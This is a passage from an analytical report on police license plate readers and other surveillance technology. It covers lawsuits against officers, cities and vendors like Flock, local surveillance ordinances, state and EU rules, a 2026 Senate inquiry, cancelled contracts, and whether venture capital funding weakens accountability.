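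Legality therefore depends on the number and position of the cameras. A city could lawfully install its first 200, then make the network unlawful by adding more. Neither the city nor Flock, whose business depends on adding cameras, would have a clear warning of when that would happen.

The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that ruled against Baltimore's planes. In a brief there, NYU School of Law (2026) cited the $1.9 million settlement with the Colorado family whom police held at gunpoint. The Institute for Justice lists both the Norfolk case and its federal suit against San Jose, California, as active. EFF and the ACLU also sued San Jose in state court in November 2025, on behalf of two community groups. That suit relies on California's constitution, which expressly protects privacy, so a victory wouldn't depend on how federal judges read *Chatrie*.

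Defendants can sometimes use state law too. An Oklahoma state court excluded plate reader evidence in 2024. Tom Gann, a Republican state legislator, argued in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024) that state law already prohibited using the cameras.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police used legal orders to make a company hand over data. Federal agencies have also bought phone location data from brokers, who get it from apps, and have argued that a purchase isn't a search because nobody is compelled to sell.

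*Chatrie* doesn't settle whether buying the information counts as an intrusion. In one passage the Court describes the intrusion as happening when police "demand" the information, and in another when they "acquire" it. "Acquire" would cover a purchase. For the phone owner, a purchase and a demand differ little, since the police learn the same things and the owner has no say in either case.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying phone and internet customers' records without a court order. It would also have covered data that a company obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms, which could have included Clearview's. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Its opponents said police would lose information that any private company could still buy.

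The bill would probably have done little about plate readers, because a passing driver isn't a customer of the company that photographs the plate. The Fourth Amendment limits the government and private parties acting as its agents, so it may not apply when a shop or homeowners' association rents a camera for its own reasons and later shares the scans.

### Why an officer, a city and a vendor face different rules

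Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. The rules differ greatly for the three possible defendants.

**The officer** can claim qualified immunity unless the law was already clear, so the first driver harmed in a new way can lose even if the officer violated the Constitution. When officers lose or settle, their employer nearly always pays.

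**The city** has no such immunity, but it isn't responsible just because it employs the officer. The driver has to show that a city policy, a widespread custom or seriously inadequate training caused the violation. So if an officer ignores a good written policy on checking alerts, the city may not be liable under this law, although some states allow ordinary negligence claims against cities.

The vendor is a private company, so Section 1983 covers it only if it was in effect acting for the state. Courts may find this when a company does a job that traditionally belongs only to government, or when it and officials act jointly. Selling equipment to police normally isn't enough. Flock does more than that, since it owns the cameras, stores the scans and sends the alerts, but the officer still decides whether to stop the car.

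That leaves state law claims for negligence or a defective product, which don't require the driver to show state action. The liability limits in the city's contract don't bind the driver, but causation is difficult to prove. Flock can argue that its system gave police a lead and that the officer's failure to compare the plates caused the harm. The driver can answer that police buy alerts to stop cars, so a gunpoint stop is a foreseeable result of a wrong alert. To test how the software misread the plate, the driver's lawyers would also have to overcome companies' trade secrecy claims.

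If vendors never pay for wrong alerts, they have little financial reason to prevent them unless a customer threatens to leave. Making vendors pay for every wrong alert would raise what small towns pay for cameras and might make officers less careful. A sensible rule would divide the cost between vendors and police according to what each could have prevented, as American courts already do in many accident cases.

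### Suits over shared data

Lawsuits over data sharing avoid some of these problems, because the harm comes from the sharing itself and the law limits who may receive the data. California passed such a law for license plate readers in 2015. It allows public agencies to share scans only with other public agencies, which the state's attorney general interprets to mean agencies in California.

In October 2025 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the city of El Cajon, alleging that its police had shared scans with agencies in more than two dozen other states despite his office's warnings. The city says the sharing is lawful and helps solve crimes. If a court accepts Bonta's reading of state law, El Cajon will have to stop, and other California cities will know that they can't share scans this way either. The suit isn't against Flock, whose network made the sharing easy.

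Drivers filed a class action against Flock in February 2026, accusing the company of breaking the same law. The suit has grown into a consolidated case in federal court in Northern California, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. Flock had faced 23 federal lawsuits by the time of that report, most of them filed in 2026.

The California law lets a person who has been harmed sue anyone who knowingly caused the harm, and a court may award at least $2,500 to each. If a million drivers qualified, the total would be:

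$2,500 × 1,000,000 = $2.5 billion

That is about five times Flock's annual recurring revenue. The drivers must still show that the sharing harmed them and that Flock knew what it was doing, and the company can argue that its customers chose the settings. Flock's admission that it ran trials with federal agencies, which some police chiefs hadn't known about, makes that defence harder. Even a small chance of losing billions could push an investor-backed company to settle. A judge might then face the same problem as in the Clearview settlement, where the company couldn't afford the claims against it.

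### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without showing that a company worked for the state. It has used this power against several surveillance vendors:

- In August 2024, Verkada, a venture-backed maker of security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million. The FTC had accused it of poor security that let hackers watch customers' cameras, but the money was a penalty for unwanted marketing emails.
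- In November 2024, Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, agreed to stop making unsupported claims about them and to let some schools cancel their contracts.
- In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.
- The same month, it moved to restrict sales of sensitive location data by Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold data to federal agencies. The order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

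State attorneys general have similar powers. Vermont's sued Clearview in 2020 over its collection of residents' photographs.

The Evolv remedy would suit police technology well, because it releases buyers who relied on a false claim. A case about Flock's accuracy would be harder to win. The company advertises fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, which may be true as worded, so the FTC would have to show that reasonable police forces take it to mean the real error rate. A case about Flock's security may be easier. In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the FTC to investigate Flock for letting users log in with only a password. Flock began requiring more than a password nine months later.

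Injured drivers generally cannot bring consumer protection cases against vendors. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, and state consumer laws often protect only buyers, who in this market are the police.

### One driver's options

Suppose a camera misreads a 3 on a woman's plate as a 7, and the resulting number matches a stolen car's plate. Officers order her out at gunpoint without comparing her plate with the alert, handcuff her for 20 minutes and then let her go. She isn't physically injured but loses a week's work and needs counselling.

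| Whom she could sue | For what | Main obstacle | Likely chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers | An unlawful stop and excessive force | Qualified immunity | Fair, and better where an earlier case is close |
| The city | A policy or lack of training that caused the stop, or negligence under state law | One officer's mistake isn't a policy | Lower, though the city would probably pay any settlement with the officers |
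| Flock | Negligence or a defective product | The officers could have caught the error | Low and largely untested |

Her chances depend partly on where she lives. In 2009, San Francisco police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint after a plate reader made almost exactly this mistake. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful because the officer hadn't confirmed the plate himself, and the city later settled for $495,000. Officers in the western states this court covers will find it hard to claim they didn't know to check. Officers elsewhere can argue that no binding case had established that duty.

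The amounts vary widely. Green's settlement was about 14 times the $35,000 that Brandon Upchurch received, even though Upchurch was bitten by a police dog and jailed. A lawyer who takes a share of the winnings may turn down a case worth a few thousand dollars, so a driver with a strong claim but small losses might never get to court.

She would have a weaker case against the officers if the camera had read the plate correctly but another force had forgotten to delete it from the hot list, as happened to Amber Newell in Wisconsin. Officers can generally rely on another force's information. She would do better to sue the force that left the plate on the list, but the Supreme Court has held that carelessness alone doesn't violate the Constitution, so she would need a state law that allows negligence claims against that force. The police may also blame the driver. After a man in York was held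 at gunpoint over an incorrect Flock alert, the sheriff blamed an illegal plate cover, according to a July 2026 headline listed by the Institute for Justice.

A claim against Flock would be strongest if the company had known about the fault. Emails from Flock's engineers show that they knew about the recurring misreads in Roseville. If officers had held one of the affected drivers at gunpoint, a lawyer could have used those emails to argue that Flock had kept sending alerts it knew to be unreliable.

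If the woman wins only against the city, the city can't recover the money from Flock under the standard terms, but it can end the contract. In October 2026, the town council of Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6 to 1 to end its contract after someone sued for false arrest over the town's plate readers.

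## Public oversight: local votes, state laws and cancelled contracts

Cumberland's council could act without waiting for a judge to decide whether the arrest was lawful. Elected officials can drop a product because they no longer trust it, or refuse one before it has harmed anybody. They can do this only if they know about the product, and the main purpose of a surveillance ordinance is to make sure somebody tells them.

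### How a surveillance ordinance works

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that makes police ask the council before they acquire surveillance equipment. The ACLU published a model in 2016. About two dozen American cities and counties have passed a version of it, including Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The usual steps are:

1. The police announce that they want a product. They must do this for gifts, free trials, grants and borrowed equipment as well as purchases.
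2. They publish an impact report, which covers the cost, the locations and the likely effect on residents' privacy. They also draft a use policy that sets out who may search the data, why, and how long the police will keep it.
3. Residents comment at a public hearing. In Oakland, a standing commission of residents examines the proposal first and advises the council.
4. The council votes. Under the ACLU's model it should approve the product only if the benefits outweigh the costs.
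5. Every year the police report how they used the product, whom they shared data with and whether anyone broke the policy. The council can then change the rules or withdraw its approval.

Step 1 would close most of the gaps that let police buy or accept equipment without a vote. It would have required Las Vegas police to get approval for Ben Horowitz's gifts. Step 5 comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the council judges what the police have done. But the police write the yearly report, so the council learns about a breach only if the police notice and admit it.

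### Where ordinances worked and where police got around them

Cambridge passed its surveillance ordinance in 2018. Because a city manager runs the administration, the council might otherwise have had no vote on plate readers. The council approved 16 Flock cameras in early 2025. That October, as reports spread that federal agents were searching other towns' cameras, it voted to pause them, and the city switched them off. The city then learned that Flock had put up two more cameras without its knowledge, and in December it ended the contract.

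The first vote in Cambridge didn't stop anything, but the ordinance mattered because it let the council return to the question when the facts changed. The ordinance couldn't have governed the two extra cameras, because nobody at the city knew about them. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, similarly discovered 14 Flock cameras for which they had issued no permits.

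New Orleans shows how police can evade a good rule on facial recognition. A 2022 ordinance let officers use the technology only to look for particular suspects in serious crimes, and required the police to report each use to the council. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras run by a local charity, Project NOLA. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, and none appeared in the reports to the council. The police hadn't bought the cameras and didn't operate them, so there was no purchase to prompt the usual vote.

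San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, but police officers asked outside agencies to run searches for them at least five times, the Washington Post reported in 2024. The police department said it hadn't authorised the requests.

New York's council passed a weaker law, which has required police since 2020 to publish a policy for each surveillance technology but gives the council no vote on the technology itself. The city's inspector general for the police reported in 2022 that the force had written broad policies covering several products at once, which made it hard to check any single product against its rules.

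Reporters look for breaches, so these cases can't show how often police comply. The cases do suggest that an ordinance works better when it covers data the police receive from others as well as their own equipment.

### State plate reader laws

Many states leave these questions to towns. Others set limits that bind every force in the state, and the limits differ enormously.

| State | How long police may keep a scan of a car nobody is looking for | Who else may have it |
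|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Hardly anyone, since police must delete it |
| Virginia, since July 2025 | 21 days | Virginia police forces, and others with a warrant or similar order |
| Georgia | 30 months | Other law enforcement agencies |

Georgia's limit on keeping license plate scans is more than 400,000 times as long as New Hampshire's three minutes, so the two laws in effect permit different products. Three minutes is long enough for software to compare a plate with a hot list and send an alert, so New Hampshire police can still catch a stolen car as it passes. They can't look up where a car was last week. This prevents officers from stalking a former partner through stored scans, but it would also have prevented them from tracing the Brown University gunman's car the way Providence police did.

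Georgia lets police keep license plate scans and search them for any law enforcement purpose without a warrant, but makes misusing them a crime. This approach depends on catching officers afterwards. The Institute for Justice's misuse database includes dozens of Georgia cases, which show that police there catch some of these officers, but also that officers have many opportunities for misuse.

The institute's model bill for state legislatures, revised in September 2026, would require a warrant for most searches of past locations and limit how long police can keep scans and who they can share them with, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

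Someone still has to check that police follow a state law. California's 2015 law requires every force with plate readers to have a policy on using them and protecting the data. Nobody checked compliance until 2020, when the state auditor examined four forces and found that none fully complied. Their only penalty was the auditor's critical report. Los Angeles had no plate reader policy, although it was storing 320 million scans, 99.9 percent of them of cars that weren't on a hot list.

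### Texas and Florida act in 2026

In 2026 two Republican-led states took quicker routes. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop paying for plate readers. According to the Institute for Justice, in September Plano disabled its cameras, Hewitt ended its contract and the Stephens County sheriff dropped a plan to install some, all citing the lost money. Abbott's order did not ban the cameras, so towns could keep them if they paid for them themselves.

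Florida banned the cameras from the right of way of state roads, the strip of public land beside them. Panama City and Live Oak cancelled their contracts within weeks. Governor Ron DeSantis had called Flock cameras "out of control" in August and asked for legislation, the television station KTNV reported. The ban restricts where cameras stand, not what police do with their scans, so a city could presumably move its cameras to its own land.

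Crump objected that federal grants bring surveillance to towns whose councils never properly debated it. The Texas order had the same flaw, except that it took surveillance away. Hewitt lost its cameras because a grant ended, and nobody had to decide whether its officers had used them well. If a later governor restores the money, Hewitt will be no better prepared to decide whether to accept it.

### The European Union's bans

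The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans concern products that American police have bought.

The first forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment based on objective facts that link the person to a crime. A purely automatic version of Chicago's list would probably fall under the ban, but Los Angeles could have argued that its points system didn't rely solely on profiling because analysts reviewed it. Maps like PredPol's rate places, not people, so the ban generally doesn't cover them.

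The other ban covers building or expanding a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. That describes Clearview's method. But the Act applies to companies that sell in the EU or whose results are used there, and Clearview says it has no European customers.

National authorities have been able to fine offenders since 2 August 2025, although many member states missed that deadline for appointing them. The maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, which the Act expressly says include start-ups, it is whichever is lower:

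7% × €20 million in revenue = €1.4 million

A start-up of that size could therefore be fined at most €1.4 million, whereas France alone fined Clearview €20 million under the older privacy law. The lower maximum protects young firms from ruin, but it also means the smallest fines apply to companies still growing on their investors' money. Such a company might reasonably treat €1.4 million as a cost of entering the market, and an order to stop would hurt it more.

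### Congress asks questions

No US federal law specifically governs license plate readers. On 26 August 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an inquiry into Flock. In a letter to Garrett Langley, he wrote, "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). He gave Flock until 8 September to produce documents.

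Hawley asked Flock for information that outsiders have lacked. His request included a list of all known or suspected misuse since 2021, files on the cameras' accuracy and security, contracts with local governments, and the names of investors, according to Solender (2026), in *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras*. Flock said it would answer the questions directly and explain its safeguards. If it didn't, Hawley could seek a subpoena, but he would need the subcommittee's Democratic leadership to agree.

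Senator Josh Hawley's letter also repeated the mistake of blaming Flock for 161 wrong stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles, which had come from Axon's in-car cameras. About a week later, he extended the inquiry to Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*, 2026).

Hawley invited the heads of all four companies to a hearing on 23 September, and none testified. Verkada said that its chief executive couldn't attend, that it has no national network and that customers see only their own data. The invitations went out only the week before, so the chief executives may already have had commitments, but a company can send someone else.

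The senators heard instead from five other witnesses, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026). Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, had spent 13 days in jail, three of them in solitary confinement, over a crash that killed three people. A Flock camera had photographed her black Dodge Durango about three miles away, but a witness had described the car in the crash as a maroon Durango. Prosecutors dropped the charges seven months later. The police drew the wrong conclusion from a photograph that seems to have been accurate, although some coverage blamed wrong data.

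Residents of Pinal County, Arizona, worried that people were recognisable in Flock's pictures. The sheriff, Ross Teeple, told senators that the company had said the resolution was too low for that, while he was looking at pictures in which he could recognise the person (Figueroa, 2026, *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*). "They would not give me answers," he said, so he ended the contract. Hawley had also wanted answers, but he had no contract to end and could only invite the company to appear.

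Several bills were already before Congress, and two more followed within ten days of the hearing.

| Main sponsor | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) | Require written approval before each search, regular audits and deletion within 10 days, and ban face recognition on the cameras |
| Sanders, Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez (left-wing independent and Democrats) | Ban federal use, withhold federal money from states that use the cameras, and let people sue the federal government |
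| Massie (Republican) | Ban federal spending on the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security |
| Self (Republican) | Limit federal funds, and require a warrant for federal searches of local Flock data except in emergencies |
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | Withhold some transport money from states that don't restrict the cameras to tolls, stolen cars and missing people |
| Burchett (Republican) | Ban federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people by plate or face |

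Most of these bills would work through funding, which is also how the equipment spread. Massie's is the strictest on timing. Towns would have to switch off existing systems within 180 days to keep funding under the programme concerned, according to the office of Rep. Burlison, a co-sponsor.

Hawley's bill is the only one that would have a second person check every local search. But it would also shield driver data from public records requests. Members of the public have caught several officers by reading released search logs, including the Milwaukee officer Hawley cites in his letter. If the shield covered those logs, it would remove one of the few checks that have worked. The ACLU's Chad Marlow called the bills from both parties a good sign but told Smalley that only a ban would keep people safe. In early October it was unclear whether congressional leaders would find time for a vote before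 the new Congress.

### How many governments have cancelled

Local governments have moved faster. The Institute for Justice counted 284 that cancelled or did not renew plate reader contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The San Francisco Standard counted 82 terminated Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026.

Timing explains most of the gap. The Standard stopped counting before the summer of 2026, when The Washington Post reported on officers who had stalked people and Hawley began his inquiry. At least 89 of the institute's 284 entries, nearly a third, date from September and the first three weeks of October 2026. The institute's list is also broader, including contracts with any maker, contracts that ran out and plans that towns dropped before installation. Only 61 of those 89 entries were early terminations.

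Neither number is exact. The institute's list seems to include Newburgh, New York, twice, but it leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier, so it understates how many customers Flock has lost. When Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* appeared in August, DeFlock, a campaign group that maps the cameras, had a third tally of 23 since July, which included rejected contracts and deactivated cameras.

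The institute's notes on the 89 cancellations give some idea of how many involved a judgement on the cameras or the company. Five followed the Texas or Florida orders. A few were mainly about money, as in Itasca County, Minnesota, which called the contract "easy money to cut". For most of the others, the notes list residents' objections, privacy, misuse or distrust of Flock. Officials in Maries County, Missouri, dropped Flock after its representatives missed a meeting. Sheriffs and police chiefs made many of the decisions themselves, without a council vote.

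The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave a different reason, saying that the system had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. The network effect that helped Flock grow can also work in reverse, since the network loses the scans of each town that leaves.

If Flock gained ten customers for each one it lost, as Langley claims, the 284 losses counted by the institute would imply about 2,840 new customers. Most of these would probably be businesses and homeowners' associations, because the number of police forces using Flock has grown by only a few hundred. The 284 losses equal less than 6 percent of Flock's roughly 5,000 agencies, so the great majority have stayed.

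Some cities have renewed their contracts in public, despite opposition. Carrollton, Texas, renewed 82 Flock cameras on 15 September, while Plano's were being shut off, although residents objected to the surveillance, the lack of transparency and the cost. *It's the best tool we have* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026) takes its title from the argument for keeping them. Oklahoma City renewed too. A council that renews after hearing objections exercises as much oversight as one that refuses, provided it examined how officers had used the cameras.

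Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025. In May 2026, after a shooting spree across the city, its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the cameras could have helped police find the three suspects sooner.

### When the city buys from somebody else

Reno, Nevada, ended its Flock contract in October 2026. It wanted its next supplier to leave the data under the city's control, with clear privacy rules and automatic audit trails (Aldrete, 2026, *Reno is latest city in Nevada to end contract with Flock Safety*). Less than two weeks later, the council voted 5 to 2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Mayor Hillary Schieve was among those who later criticised the vote (Johnson and Shaw, 2026, *We got this incredibly wrong*).

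Denver's council rejected a Flock contract in May 2025, and the city spent months arguing over a replacement. On 31 March 2026 the council approved a shorter, one-year contract with Axon by 7 votes to 6. Some members objected that a city task force hadn't yet written the surveillance ordinance that should govern the cameras, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026).

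| | Denver | Reno |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 year | 8 years |
| Price | $150,000 for 50 cameras | $21.8 million, with plate readers as one part |
| Average per year | $150,000 | about $2.7 million |
| Next chance to refuse renewal | 2027 | 2034 |

Denver's proposal would settle most of the questions its earlier vote left open. It would cut the cameras from 111 to 50 and limit searches to Denver's police and the fire department's arson investigators. Officers would need a case number and a reason, and the city would keep scans for 21 days. The city would own the data, which nobody could sell or use to train AI, according to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026). Cancelling Flock gave the city the chance to demand these terms. If officers follow them, residents will be considerably less exposed than under the old system.

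The terms are in a contract, though, and the next contract could drop them, whereas an ordinance would bind every supplier. Denver can at least reopen the question every year. Reno's agreement will run for eight years, the length of two council terms, and if an audit in 2028 finds misuse, the council will be arguing with a company that supplies much more than the city's plate readers. Pamela Mullins, who chairs the human rights commission in Covington, Kentucky, made this objection when her city signed a ten-year Axon contract in September. "We lose negotiating power, we lose flexibility," she told commissioners, according to WVXU's *Covington will get AI, tasers and a drone from Axon* (2026).

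Covington left plate readers out of its contract. Tempe, Arizona, made the same choice in a $7 million purchase of Axon cameras for police cars (The State Press' *Tempe approves Axon contract to include non-ALPR cameras in police vehicles* (2026)). Englewood, Colorado, rejected replacement plate readers from Axon, and Albany, California, rejected replacements from Motorola. Other cities changed suppliers. Fresno's council approved Axon readers in December despite residents' protests (Morano's *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (2026)).

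Officials in these cities often say they have bought better terms. In Glenwood Springs, Colorado, the council heard that its Axon contract was stronger than the Flock one on storage, retention and control over the vendor, according to the Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract*. That may well be true, and a city should get credit for it. But changing vendors doesn't achieve much by itself, since the false alerts in Los Angeles came through Axon's cameras and Forest Park's sharing with the border agency went through Motorola's system.

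## What investors answer for, and whether venture funding is the cause

Several cities that dropped Flock bought from Axon, a publicly traded company. If venture funding makes police technology hard to hold to account, that switch should help. Venture firms have paid nothing in the police cases so far, largely because US law requires little of them.

### What the law requires

A fund that buys shares in a company can normally lose only what it paid for them. Suppose a court ordered Flock to pay California drivers $2.5 billion and the company could raise only $1 billion. Flock would go bankrupt and its investors' shares would probably be worthless, but the drivers couldn't collect the other $1.5 billion from Andreessen Horowitz.

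This protection, called limited liability, doesn't cover an investor's own wrongdoing. In 2019 a pharmacy, two of its executives and the private equity firm that managed it agreed to pay more than $21 million to settle claims of illegal payments for prescriptions. The US Justice Department had alleged that the firm knew of the scheme and agreed to it. To be held liable, an investor in a plate reader company would have to do something similar, such as helping to hide a known fault; pressing for faster growth wouldn't be enough.

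A venture partner on Flock's board has duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the drivers its cameras photograph. Delaware law, which governs most venture-backed companies, requires directors to at least try in good faith to monitor serious legal risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for overseeing food safety. A shareholder could make a similar claim if Flock's directors had ignored warnings about illegal data sharing, but any damages would go to Flock, not to a woman whom an officer had stalked.

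Private companies also disclose very little. When they raise money, they usually file a short form listing their directors, their executives and the amount. They generally don't have to publish accounts until they have 2,000 shareholders, not counting staff who received shares as pay, so a company can reach Flock's size without publishing any.

Clearview's cancelled settlement would have made investors pay indirectly, because the victims' 23 percent stake would have reduced everyone else's share of the company.

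### What the UN principles ask

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a much higher standard than the law does, but no court enforces them. Under them, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm it might cause or contribute to, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it publicly.

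Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) explains how the principles apply to venture firms. If a firm owns a small stake in a company that causes harm, the harm is linked to the firm through its investment. The firm should press the company to change, and if that fails it may have to sell its shares. If the firm controls the company, it may be contributing to the harm and may owe the victims a remedy. An investor with a small stake can achieve less, but it still has to check whether the company is causing harm.

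An investor in Flock could have asked how many officers had misused the cameras and how many police forces reviewed their search logs. It could also have pushed for mandatory audits years before Flock announced them.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) confirms that the principles cover venture capital funds. It finds that investors learn about human rights harms mainly from company disclosures, news reports and commercial ratings, and that the ratings mostly record existing policies and past controversies. Those sources are little help in judging a young start-up. But a venture firm can question the founders before it invests, so it has less excuse for not knowing the risks than a pension fund with thousands of holdings.

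### Amnesty's surveys

In 2021 Amnesty International assessed 53 firms against the UN principles. They were the 50 venture funds that had raised the most money over five years and three accelerators, which train and finance very young companies. Researchers read each firm's website, then wrote to its top lawyer or, failing that, a senior investor, and six firms replied.

| Result | Firms |
|---|---|
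| Might meet the UN standard | 1 (Atomico) |
| Had or were developing a relevant policy, but gave too little detail to judge | 8 |
| No evidence of human rights checks | 44 |

Amnesty International UK's *World's top ten venture capital firms all failing over human rights* lists eight of the ten largest firms as showing no evidence of human rights checks. Four of them have backed companies that sell to police: Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global backed Flock, Sequoia backed Peregrine, and Index backed BRINC. Even Atomico, a European firm that had found risks, didn't report on them publicly.

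Some of the 44 firms may have had checks that they didn't publish, and most never answered. Amnesty counted silence as failure because the principles require firms to account for what they do. That is a fair reading, but the survey therefore measured what firms could show, not how carefully they chose investments. It also didn't test whether firms with policies backed less harmful companies.

Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) describes a smaller survey, of ten venture funds and two accelerators that invested in software that produces text or images. One of the 12 said it checked for human rights problems before investing. The sample included Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global and Founders Fund, all Flock investors. The two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions, so comparing them can't show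 whether practice had improved. Neither asked specifically about police technology.

Little seems to have changed since. IHRB, a think tank, reports in *Top Ten Business and Human Rights Issues in 2026* (2025) that many responsible companies have stopped talking about their sustainability work because of political attacks. This will make it harder for outsiders to tell companies that have no policy from those that don't discuss theirs. The UN human rights office was still consulting investors about the risks of AI in April 2026, at a Tokyo meeting described in Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital*.

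### The argument that venture money makes things worse

The anthropologist Roberto González makes the case in two articles, both titled *Algorithmic policing*. The first (2024) examines PredPol, Palantir and Clearview AI. The second (2025) adds ShotSpotter and analyses how the demands of venture capital and start-up culture are reshaping police work. The law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017) that vendors' commercial interests override the openness that people expect of police. Together, these works suggest a five-step argument.

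**Investors need fast growth.** This premise is the most specific to venture capital, because a fund depends on a few companies becoming many times larger. But listed companies want growth too. Taser, now Axon, had been publicly traded for more than a decade when it sold body cameras to police in Birmingham, Alabama. The cameras cost about $180,000, and the five-year contract, including data storage, cost $889,000.

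**Companies release products early.** PredPol's history fits this premise. *Time* magazine called Santa Cruz's predictive policing programme one of the best inventions of 2011, and the city banned the technology in 2020. In *Police Technology Experiments*, Joh (2025) describes police purchases of new technology as experiments on residents without the safeguards of medical research. Police don't state what result they expect, how they will measure it or when they will stop. She adds that police would never test equipment this way if their own safety depended on it.

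Pursuing growth gives a company a reason to sell its products before anyone has tested its claims, such as Flock's claim to help solve 10 percent of crime. But buyers also have to accept those claims, and a police force that insisted on an independent trial could slow a company's sales even if its investors were impatient.

Secrecy hides faults in police surveillance. Joh's main example from 2017 is the stingray, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. Its main maker was Harris, a large, publicly listed defence contractor. In 2011, Baltimore police signed an agreement to seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, rather than disclose information about the device. A detective testified in 2015 that the force had used it 4,300 times since 2007. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges the day before an officer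 was due to testify about suspected stingray use. The secrecy served Harris's interests, but the FBI also helped impose it.

**Vendors shape what police buy and do.** Taser pointed police in Richmond, Virginia, to an exception to competitive bidding, and the force used it to sign a $2.4 million contract in December 2015. A vendor's designs can also set policy by default. In 2016 an officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, turned on his body camera only after a colleague had shot Keith Scott. The camera had saved the previous 30 seconds of video without sound, so nobody could hear what officers had said to him.

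Palantir was still a private, venture-backed company when New York's police cancelled their contract with it in 2017. The police asked for a copy of the analysis that Palantir's software had produced. Palantir handed it over but withheld the key needed to translate it for another system, citing its intellectual property.

Joh's evidence supports the claim that private vendors can weaken public control of policing. It doesn't show that venture capital is the cause, because Harris and Taser were publicly traded companies. To blame venture funding, critics need to show that venture-backed vendors behave worse than other vendors.

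### Comparing three kinds of supplier

The table compares Flock with three publicly traded companies and with the Chicago police's list of people at risk of gun violence, which ran from 2012 to 2019.

| | Flock (venture-backed) | Axon, Motorola, SoundThinking (listed) | Chicago police's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Chooses which figures to publish | Must publish accounts, but not counts of wrong alerts | Must answer records requests and inspectors |
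| Evidence before use | Relied on its own crime figures | ShotSpotter based its accuracy rate on customers' complaints | Police tested it on residents while using it |
| Data terms | Perpetual licence to anonymised data | Vary: Motorola may reuse personal data in Santa Ana, while Denver barred AI training on Axon's scans | No supplier's licence was at issue, but police scored people on arrests without convictions |
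| Response to scandal | Paused federal trials and made audits compulsory | ShotSpotter sued Vice; Axon and Motorola sent nobody to the Senate hearing | Ended the list years after a study found no benefit |

Weak evidence and slow correction appear in every column. The Chicago police had no investors to satisfy, yet their list had both faults. Officers who visited people on it were supposed to offer help. In 2016, according to records cited by Joh, 26 people with scores attended a meeting about social services, while police arrested 280. The force later described the programme as "experimental research".

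Officers also misuse systems that start-ups didn't build. According to ITIF, the Associated Press found that at least 325 officers were fired, were suspended or resigned between 2013 and 2015 for misusing confidential databases, and that another 250 cases led to lesser discipline. This count and The Washington Post's 50 cases of plate reader misuse cover different periods and kinds of case, so they don't establish which systems officers abuse more. But the database cases show that officers would still be tempted to look up former partners if Flock had no investors.

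ShotSpotter moved from venture backing to the stock market in 2017, which allows a rough test of whether venture funding makes companies less open. The year before, its chief executive compared releasing its gunshot data under public records laws to "taking someone else's Netflix subscription". Its accuracy claim and its suit against Vice suggest it was hardly more open after the listing. As a listed company, it published its accounts but not a reliable error rate. One company can't settle the question, and ShotSpotter may have kept habits it formed under venture investors.

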